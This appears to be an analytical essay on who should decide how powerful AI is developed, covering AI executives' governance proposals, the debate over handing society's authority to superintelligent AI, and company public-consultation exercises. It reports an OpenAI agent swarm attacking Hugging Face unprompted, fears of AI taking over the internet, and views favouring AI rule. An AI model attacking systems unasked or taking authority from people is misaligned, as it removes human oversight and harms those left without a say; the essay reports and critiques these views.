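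Later in the interview, Amodei gave a less orderly picture of how decisions get made. He worried that someone would walk into his office with a half-page memo and give him two minutes to pick A or B. He imagined replying, "I don't know. I have to eat lunch. Let's do B," and this turning out to be the most consequential decision ever. The case was hypothetical, but in raising it he conceded that one distracted person could settle something enormous before a legislature, or even the rest of the company, hears about it.

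### Slowing down to make room for the public

One of the main reasons developers give for deciding things themselves is that there is no time to consult anyone. Someone who believes this could try to make more time. Amodei proposed roughly that in September 2026, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

When campaigners first asked for a slowdown in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about AI's dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

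His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between the companies are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

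Amodei discussed the public's role briefly. He wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. He mainly wanted the extra time for technical work on keeping AI under control. He offered society a say in how AI is "used", which means after companies have built it. The academics in the UCL survey also wanted the public involved at that stage.

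Amodei went further in his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and would pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would apply while a company was still developing a model, so a legislature that passed and enforced them would have binding power over one of the biggest upstream decisions.

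But he wanted legislators to decide how fast to develop powerful AI, not whether to develop it. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits would be great and companies could build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". "We" here means Anthropic, so the company would be judging whether its own work was safe to continue. Embedded evaluators could better inform that judgement, but the company would still make it.

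### What the other chief executives have proposed

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects. They also wanted people around the world to "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", though they admitted that they didn't yet know how to design such a process. Within those bounds, each user would have a lot of control over how their own AI behaved.

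That would be a real transfer of power over an AI's values, if anyone built it, but it would not cover whether to create superintelligence. Altman and his co-founders argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

Since then, Altman has talked more about "agency". "I want people to have the agency over the future," he said in November 2026, in remarks that Mills quotes. In an interview with Politico the month before, he had spoken of accepting some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits and for people's agency. Societies regularly make this kind of trade-off with cars and medicines, and people can judge it without knowing anything about machine learning, but somebody has to decide whether to accept it. A person who can make an AI do whatever they like has a lot of agency in their own life, but no influence over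 how much risk their neighbours or OpenAI may impose on them. Altman's *Our principles* also calls for democratic processes, so he seems to want both individual agency and collective decisions.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind mainly favours international institutions. In early 2025 he proposed an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, an inspectorate to watch for unsafe projects, and something like a "technical UN" above them, in which many countries would have a voice. These resemble the bodies that AI researchers trusted most in the 2019 survey. Scientists and officials would run them, and the public would take part only through governments, not all of which are elected.

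Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called for a government "referee" in September 2023, after a meeting between technology executives and US senators. But he expects no human institution to be in charge once superintelligence arrives. If he is right, a regulator can only influence what kind of AI takes over. Mills reports that Musk recently repeated his old prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors", although he has backed technology that links brains to computers in the hope of keeping humans competitive.

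In his letters, Mark Zuckerberg says each person should direct their own superintelligence, while Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

| Leader | Who should decide | About what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Legislatures, and perhaps a coalition of elected governments | The pace of development and whether a dangerous model may go ahead | Legislation now, joint governance after years of work |
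| Altman | People worldwide, by a process nobody has designed, and individual users | The limits and default behaviour of AI, then each person's own use | No date |
| Hassabis | International scientific and inspection bodies | How to develop AGI safely | Before AGI arrives |
| Musk | A government regulator | Safety | Until superintelligence arrives |
| Zuckerberg | Individual users, with company directors setting the safety criteria | What each person's AI does | As users get access |

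These leaders' companies depend on the goodwill of politicians and customers, so their public statements show what each leader is willing to defend, which may not be what he thinks. The statements also come from different years. Amodei's views in particular changed a lot between the February interview, when he warned against hasty legislation, and November, when he outlined a law.

### Asked how, never whether

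Every answer in the table assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI. Lovely, a journalist writing a book about the race to build AGI, thinks this leaves out the most important decision. He argues that for a technology as transformative as Amodei expects, a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking "whether to build it in the first place". Companies instead ask people how they would adjust an AI that is coming anyway, and remain free to ignore the replies. He calls this little more than "market research". David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, has made a similar criticism.

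Lovely asked Amodei whether the American public, or any country's public, would choose to build a technology meant to replace its labour. Lovely also asked whether any electorate would agree to allow recursive self-improvement if the decision went to a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of the Brexit vote.

He is confident that they would refuse, but polls don't quite establish that. The majority in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted to wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, and some of them would presumably accept it then. Polls also don't show what people would decide after hearing the case for new medicines as well as the case about jobs.

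Lovely also writes that nothing Amodei has said about democratic governance addresses the objection. Amodei has at least discussed the choice in his November essay, where he recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all and deciding that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He thought careful builders could reduce the risk and, because many groups could build powerful AI, that a careful company could also do so by getting others to copy its safety practices. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

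Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer Lovely's question. Amodei explains why building AI is a good idea, but Lovely is asking who had the right to decide that for everyone who would bear the risk. If Amodei's reasons are good, he could put them to voters and try to persuade them.

Amodei's best reply is that no electorate can settle the question. A vote in the United States would not bind China, so Americans who voted against superintelligence might get it anyway, from a government they trust less. Voters would really be choosing who builds it. But this reply doesn't address Lovely's question about whether any country's public would agree. If no public anywhere wants superintelligence, governments have a reason to negotiate an end to it, and Amodei already wants them to negotiate over its pace. He has to believe that a treaty to slow down is feasible but a treaty to stop is not.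 That could be right, because a country that agrees to slow down gives up less and has less reason to cheat. But either treaty would need a way to check what happens inside other countries' data centres.

Lovely also objects to the timing, and this complaint is stronger. Amodei said joint governance would take years, but he has also written that what he calls "powerful AI" could exist as soon as 2027. On that schedule, elected governments would take charge after the most important decisions had been made. Amodei's plan for pacing would help only if it slowed AI development by years, but in September he was hoping for "an extra year or two".

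Lovely overreaches when he concludes that there seems to be no world in which Amodei would accept being fully subordinate to governments. If governments could block a model, or if the law limited how fast a company may go, Anthropic would be subordinate on those matters. Lovely's comparison with nuclear weapons is better. Few people would be content if an entrepreneur had built the first bomb and was merely open to governments having a say in its use. Governments have so far treated the AI companies' leaders more like peers. Lovely notes that when Amodei, Altman and Hassabis met the G7 leaders in June 2026, the organisers seated them all at the same table.

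### Letting AI decide

A handover means letting AI systems, rather than any group of people, make important decisions for society. What people in the industry say about it is easy to misread, because someone who expects a handover may either dread it or look forward to it, and someone who wants AI to take over a particular job, such as driving, may not want it to govern anybody.

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that a consensus had formed "among some employees" at Anthropic that humanity will, "and in many cases should", safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Nobody outside the company knows how many employees expect this to happen and how many think it should. Mills's only sources for the claim are unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

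Mills also cites a slide about Anthropic's product vision, which came out during a lawsuit and used the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box" for the better world the company had in mind. The slide shows that someone at Anthropic once put the idea in those terms, but it is several years old, and the phrase might be half a joke.

Supporters of handing control to AI often use self-driving cars as an analogy. They argue that once statistics show software crashes less often than people do, it makes sense for people to drive much less. If AI could also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, they say, refusing to let it do so would lead to deaths, and keeping control would become irrational or even unethical.

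This argument works for driving because nearly everyone agrees on what a crash is and wants fewer of them. But in government, people disagree about how to weigh liberty against safety, or the interests of the old against those of the young, so nobody could use statistics to show that an AI governs better without first choosing what to measure. That choice is the political decision, and handing government over to an AI would not remove it. With coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky tried to get around this by having the AI work out what people would want on reflection.

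### What Amodei had said before

The headline of Mills's report attributed the vision of surrendering human agency to Anthropic as a company. The evidence about Amodei himself consists of on-the-record remarks about quite different things.

- In a February 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- That month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
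- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and would be "ordering humans" or other AI systems around.
- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", with their judgement perhaps derived from human values.

The first and third are about automating particular work. A hospital could let an AI choose treatments, or a laboratory could let one assign experiments, without voters losing any power. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because deciding when to kill is something states normally keep under human command. The last comes closest to a handover, since deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. Amodei raised it as a possibility but did not recommend it. He has also said that there will be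 "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even when people make worse decisions.

These remarks support the claim that he wants extensive automation. Concluding from them that he wants AI to govern requires assuming that automating enough tasks amounts to letting AI govern.

### The replies from Amodei and his rivals

Amodei answered on the day the report appeared. He called the accusation absurd and wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, as Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). According to *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), he also argued that the case against autocracy applies in exactly the same way to government by AI.

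This is a stronger position than saying that AI isn't yet good enough to rule. People usually object even to a competent dictator, because nobody gave him the right to rule and nobody can remove him. If the same objection applies to AI, proof that an AI governs brilliantly would not be enough to justify letting it rule. Even a majority vote to hand over power would be suspect if later voters couldn't reverse it.

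He distinguished governing from doing particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thought more autonomy was "clearly desirable in many cases" when an AI is driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

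With that last limit, the distinction between tasks and government becomes less clear. Building the next model is a task, and Anthropic has been automating it quickly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the company's code by September. Yet whoever designs the next model largely determines what it will value and how well people can control it. If AI did this without people understanding the result, humans could lose control of AI's future even though no government had agreed to it. Amodei evidently sees the problem, since Anthropic had said earlier in November that it would not be safe to let Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight.

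The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. An explicit written denial should still count for more than an inference about what someone thinks, especially when he has given his reasons. But Amodei's denial is weaker evidence of what his colleagues think. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, but that is its present policy and doesn't contradict a report about what employees hope for later.

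Other executives rejected a handover too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He also found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement. Altman's remark about agency was part of the same dispute, though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him, as Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). The criticism is fair, because all these companies sell models that do more and more work without supervision. The companies also have a commercial reason to use the slogans. Mills reports, citing unnamed sources, that some AI leaders are privately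 frustrated by talk of turning over decisions because they fear it feeds a public backlash, so some of them may object to the talk more than to the idea.

### Expecting it without wanting it

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, has made the fullest public argument against handover from inside a frontier AI company. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he published on OpenAI's website on 18 November, states his own views and is adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard the month before.

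The "silent consensus" that OpenAI executive Dean Ball rejects is a forecast, largely shared by researchers, that AI will surpass human abilities and so become better suited to running companies and governments. In a lecture, Ball said it "is not consensus because people agree it is good" but because they share the intuition "that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

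This kind of handover could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose a company run by AI makes faster and better decisions than one run by people. Its human-run competitors would have to copy it or go out of business, and governments may face the same pressure from other governments. Each step would be a sensible response to the last, and voters might never get a chance to say no.

Ball said he "despises" the consensus and thinks its supporters have misjudged how fast AI displaces people. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he argued, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is useful evidence of how fast change happens but weaker evidence of the final result, because institutions could change slowly and still end up in the same place. Ball conceded this, saying that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, many of liberalism's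 basic principles may have to "go out the window".

The writer Ruxandra Teslo met the same fatalism after moving to San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (2026), her account of her first three weeks there, opens with an unnamed man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop it from arriving. He still thought such rule much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

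His view combines two ideas that other developers have raised, that AGI is inevitable and that extinction is the thing to avoid. If the only alternatives are a kind machine and a lethal one, the public has nothing to decide, because everybody would choose the kind one. Teslo disputes the premise, arguing that people still have some authority over how the technology develops. She also can't see at what point most of humanity is supposed to consent.

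Other people Teslo describes do want to hand control to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is influential in Silicon Valley but doesn't run an AI company, wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. A few would even accept the end of the human species if something better replaced it. Teslo thinks Musk has accepted this possibility, and quotes him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system.

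Nobody has measured how common any of these views is. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo was a newcomer, and she based the estimate on her impression of the people she met. The community also includes many people who don't build AI, and its supporters of handover could include both people who long for it and people who merely prefer it to extinction.

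A few people would have to build the AI, decide that it was trustworthy and switch it on before any handover, a step Alexander describes with the phrase "to our own satisfaction". People who favour a handover don't necessarily think that a small group of humans deserves to rule, and they may distrust their own managers as much as they distrust voters. Rejecting a handover could also leave decisions to a few people. Wang and Altman want humans to stay in control, but humans would still be in control if five chief executives made every important decision about AI.

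## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked ordinary people how AI should behave. Typical questions were what a chatbot should say about politics, or how much an AI agent should do without being asked. None of the exercises covered whether to build more powerful systems, or how fast. The exercises differed a lot in how they combined thousands of opinions and in what the companies did with the results.

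### From a thousand Americans to a trained model

The best-documented exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). At the time, Claude's constitution was a list of 58 principles that Anthropic's staff had compiled. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the AI's values. The nonprofit's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that CIP liked the list format because a model that follows written principles could follow principles the public had written.

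Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the votes became a model:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They had to have some familiarity with generative AI, because people in the pilot who lacked it sent in confused suggestions.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an open-source website called Polis. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
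3. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it judged irrelevant. That left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by how much support it had in both.
5. Starting with the highest score, they took statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
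6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
7. Anthropic trained a model on the result. For each prompt, a grader model compared two possible answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices trained another model to score answers, and the chatbot learned to give answers that scored well.

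Several choices in these steps could have changed the outcome. Huang and colleagues thought that screening people for familiarity with AI would do little harm, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. That is a much stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably represents Americans who were already interested in AI.

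The organisers removed about three quarters of the statements during moderation. Many were duplicates, but others were requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. The organisers also rejected a proposal to bar people with a criminal record from using the AI, because they had decided in advance to ask only about how the AI behaves, not who may use it.

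Anthropic published a list of the judgement calls it made, along with the data and code, so anyone who disagrees with a choice can redo the analysis.

### How Polis scores agreement

Polis can rank statements by a score meant to stop a large group from simply outvoting a small one. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each opinion group, take the number of agree votes plus 1, divide by the total number of votes plus 2, and then multiply the results for all the groups:

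score = (agrees in group 1 + 1) / (votes in group 1 + 2) × (agrees in group 2 + 1) / (votes in group 2 + 2) × …

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when few people have voted, and they prevent division by zero when nobody has.

Suppose one group has 900 people, the other has 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 900 | Agree in group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
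|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 80% | 70% | 79% | 721/902 × 71/102 ≈ 0.56 |
| Statement Y | 100% | 30% | 93% | 901/902 × 31/102 ≈ 0.30 |

Y has 140 more supporters than X, but X scores nearly twice as high because it has broad support in both groups.

Collective Constitutional AI used a version of this rule. Huang and colleagues' equation multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement and doesn't show the added 1 and 2. This makes almost no difference for X and Y, since 0.8 × 0.7 is also 0.56, but it could matter for a statement few people saw. If only three people in a group voted and all agreed, the plain rate would be 1, while Polis's adjusted estimate would be 0.8.

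The project's cut-off was a score of 0.723, so neither X nor Y would have made it into the constitution. A statement needed about 85 percent support in each group, or 72 percent in one if the other was unanimous. In the raw data, the larger group had 708 people and the smaller had 386. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller group would have just missed the cut-off, even though about nine in ten participants would have agreed with it.

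A legal paper, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the larger group couldn't pass a rule that the smaller group opposed. But the score protects only minorities that the software recognises as a group, and here it found two groups. A religious minority whose members were spread across both could be outvoted as easily as in any other poll. The result also depends heavily on how the software groups people. If it had put all 1,000 people in the example into a single group, Y would have scored 0.93 and X 0.79.

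Requiring so much agreement also leaves out the questions that divide people. The statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights did not pass, and neither did the statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot still has to answer when these values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

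### How the public's model compared

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" model followed the participants' principles, and the "Standard" model followed the ones Anthropic used for Claude. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

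| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School maths problems | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Elo is a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. On the usual scale, a gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic, in its own account, reports no significant difference. Their paper labels the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it isn't certain which model did better.

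The clearest difference was in bias. The test uses questions about people that can't be answered from the information given, and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes instead. The Public model relied on them less often in every category, with especially large improvements on disability and physical appearance. The public's principle about disabled people may explain the improvement on disability.

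More surprisingly, the Public model's answers to opinion polls resembled those of Americans slightly less than the Standard model's did, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give a political opinion. If so, the training may have worked as intended, because people can want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting it to share their views. But when asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

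None of these tests directly measured whether the Public model followed its constitution, and the researchers had no good way to do so. They also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it noticeably less capable, but not that the resulting model follows the principles the participants chose.

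Anthropic used the public's constitution as the rules for a research model, but for its product it kept its own constitution and treated the public's as suggestions. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic wrote in its technical documentation that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI pays others to experiment

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to test their own methods. In May 2023, its *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting a representative group of people set rules for AI. OpenAI expected each team to involve at least 500 participants. Teams could choose from questions such as when a chatbot should give medical or legal advice, or whom an image generator should depict when someone asks for "a CEO".

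OpenAI said from the start that the programme's results would not be binding, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than finding better ways to get them. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, a *Time* article about the programme, Perrigo (2024) also raised the question of whether the results would bind the company.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for grants, and that the winners combined opinions in different ways. One team gave participants tokens to spread across statements to show how strongly they felt. Another asked experts to judge particular cases and built rules from their judgements, much as courts develop case law. A third, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that opposing groups could all support. Its guidelines for US participants, including one on vaccine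 information, all had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

The same team found a small group in every session who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. A majority vote would have overruled them each time. Polis's score might have prevented this, but only if the software had identified them as a separate group.

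Some of the programme's teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were happier with how the models behaved. Online consultations may therefore make the public look more satisfied than it is. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a company that asks once and relies on the answer for years may be following views people no longer hold.

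OpenAI did not name any change to ChatGPT that came from the grants, but it set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to train models.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

That team's main public exercise came in August 2025 with OpenAI's *Collective alignment*. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each sensitive request that a user might make, and explained their choices. They had to read English but could write in their own language.

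OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's rulebook, which participants didn't read. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. The Spec is vague in places, so the reasoning model had to interpret it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from what the Spec says.

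OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept whatever brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to deal with indirect hints of suicide, but one person can't read responses from millions of people.

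The proposals went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an AI news summary, lists the most contentious ones:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content meant for a broad audience.
- Participants also supported political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because it feared manipulation on a large scale.
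- They supported letting consenting adults generate erotica, and OpenAI put off that decision.

OpenAI's refusal on tailored political content is easy to defend. A participant who sees one persuasive letter can't tell what would happen if someone sent a different version to every voter, and OpenAI points out that its study didn't ask people to consider such effects. But OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked the same people again. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether it had understood their views.

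OpenAI also wrote that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes earlier pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, that informed some changes to the Spec in February 2025. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) analyzes the August study further. Participants in that study had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The criteria sometimes conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the AI should avoid moral or religious commentary, while another was that it should include relevant Islamic context.

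The researchers kept about 15,000 criteria and made a shorter version with up to four compatible ones for each prompt. To test them, they asked 685 of the original participants and 297 others to rank new answers. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, which they matched about 75 percent of the time.

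Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, because it favours the criteria with the highest average ratings. Polis would give a criterion a lower score if one group disliked it. OpenAI released the data for measuring how models behave, and noted that the criteria represent the participants' views, not the company's. It did not commit to training its models on the criteria.

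### Meta's forums

Meta has consulted the public more often than the other two companies, and it gives participants more time to think. It runs its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read background material, discuss it in online groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator, and question a panel of experts. They take the same kind of survey before and after, so the results show how discussion changed their views.

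The forums on AI have covered these topics:

| Forum | Participants | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Principles for AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How AI agents should interact with users |
| November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents, in an "industry-wide" forum |
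| 2025 | 319 in the United States | AI wearables |

In the 2023 forum, participants considered whether chatbots should be original or predictable, and which human traits should be off-limits. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), another 1,108 people formed a control group that answered questions without deliberating, which helps separate the effects of the discussion from changes that would have happened anyway. The lab recruited separately in each country and treats the results as four independent deliberations. It published its findings on wearables in June 2026 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

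The forums produce survey percentages and a summary of the discussions, not a list of rules, and they have no formula like Polis's for deciding which proposals pass. Teams at Meta read the findings and decide what to do with them. Meta wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the public's feedback was meant to "complement" the input it already gets from experts.

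Meta promises to report what each forum changes. Its list, updated in March 2026, includes only one product change, a tool that automatically mutes abusive speech in its virtual worlds, which came from a 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse. Meta says that forums often deal with long-term questions, so their influence can take time and spread over many decisions. That may be true, but more than two years after the first forum on AI chatbots, Meta did not identify any change to its chatbots that came from the participants.

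The wording of the questions also limited what people could decide. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), the 2024 forum asked "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" This wording presupposes that agents will be proactive, though someone who thinks an agent should do nothing until told could still say so in the discussion.

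NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent during the 2023 forum. That is a difference of about 18 people among the 393 Americans who took part. Meta had asked people for their views on its products, but the trade publication MediaPost saw the results as a guide to changing those views. Its article *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested that the advertising industry could learn from the findings and run campaigns to teach consumers about AI.

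### Who wrote Claude's 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains at length how Claude should think and why. It was no longer a list that the public could vote on. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote most of the document. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also made large contributions. It also credits "several Claude models" and people outside the company.

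Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. One is Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. The other, Brendan McGuire, studied computer science and leads a parish in Los Altos, California. Observer's *The Priest Inside Anthropic's A.I* reports that he left the technology industry for the priesthood and that his congregation includes some of Silicon Valley's AI researchers. Anthropic has said more generally that it consulted experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

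Anthropic chose the outsiders it consulted for their expertise. A bishop may know what many Catholics believe, but Catholics didn't choose him to negotiate for them with an AI company. In 2023, a thousand Americans supplied the principles for an experimental Anthropic model, but a few employees and their advisers wrote the 2026 document that shapes the AI people actually use.

There is a good case for asking experts, since a moral theologian who reads the whole text can find a contradiction that a thousand people voting on short statements would miss. Amodei's explanation, that a set of connected principles is harder to put to the public than a list, is also partly persuasive. But OpenAI's study, whatever its flaws, offers a way around this difficulty. Its participants judged answers to particular requests instead of editing the Model Spec, and the researchers worked out which passages those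 judgements called into question. Anthropic could do the same with Claude's constitution.

Anthropic has invited criticism of Claude's constitution since publishing it. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues quote the company's hope that "an external community can arise to critique documents like this" and recommend that Anthropic define the constitution's ethical terms by reference to human rights law. Anyone can respond in this way, but people with the time and training to criticise a long philosophical document are unlikely to be representative of the public.

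Anthropic expects to keep revising the constitution, and it has no obligation to ask anyone first. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi says he would like Anthropic to promise to at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus about any change, and to say publicly if it overrides them. That would be a real constraint on Anthropic's executives, but it would give a formal voice only to one employee and an AI, not to the public.

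### Which step each exercise reached

Every company kept the right to refuse what participants asked for, so the exercises informed or consulted the public but never gave it binding power.

| Exercise | Known change to a product | Who could refuse | Step for the public | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | One principle on disability rights | Anthropic | Consultation | No |
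| Democratic Inputs (2023–24) | None named | OpenAI | Consultation, as a trial of methods | Not as grants, but it led to OpenAI's own studies |
| Collective alignment (2025) | Clearer rules on political content | OpenAI | Consultation | Partly, with pilots before it and a test of the criteria after it |
| Meta's forums on AI (2023–25) | None named | Meta | Consultation | Yes, on different topics |
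| Claude's constitution (2026) | The whole document | Anthropic | Information, with open comment after publication | Anthropic expects to revise it |

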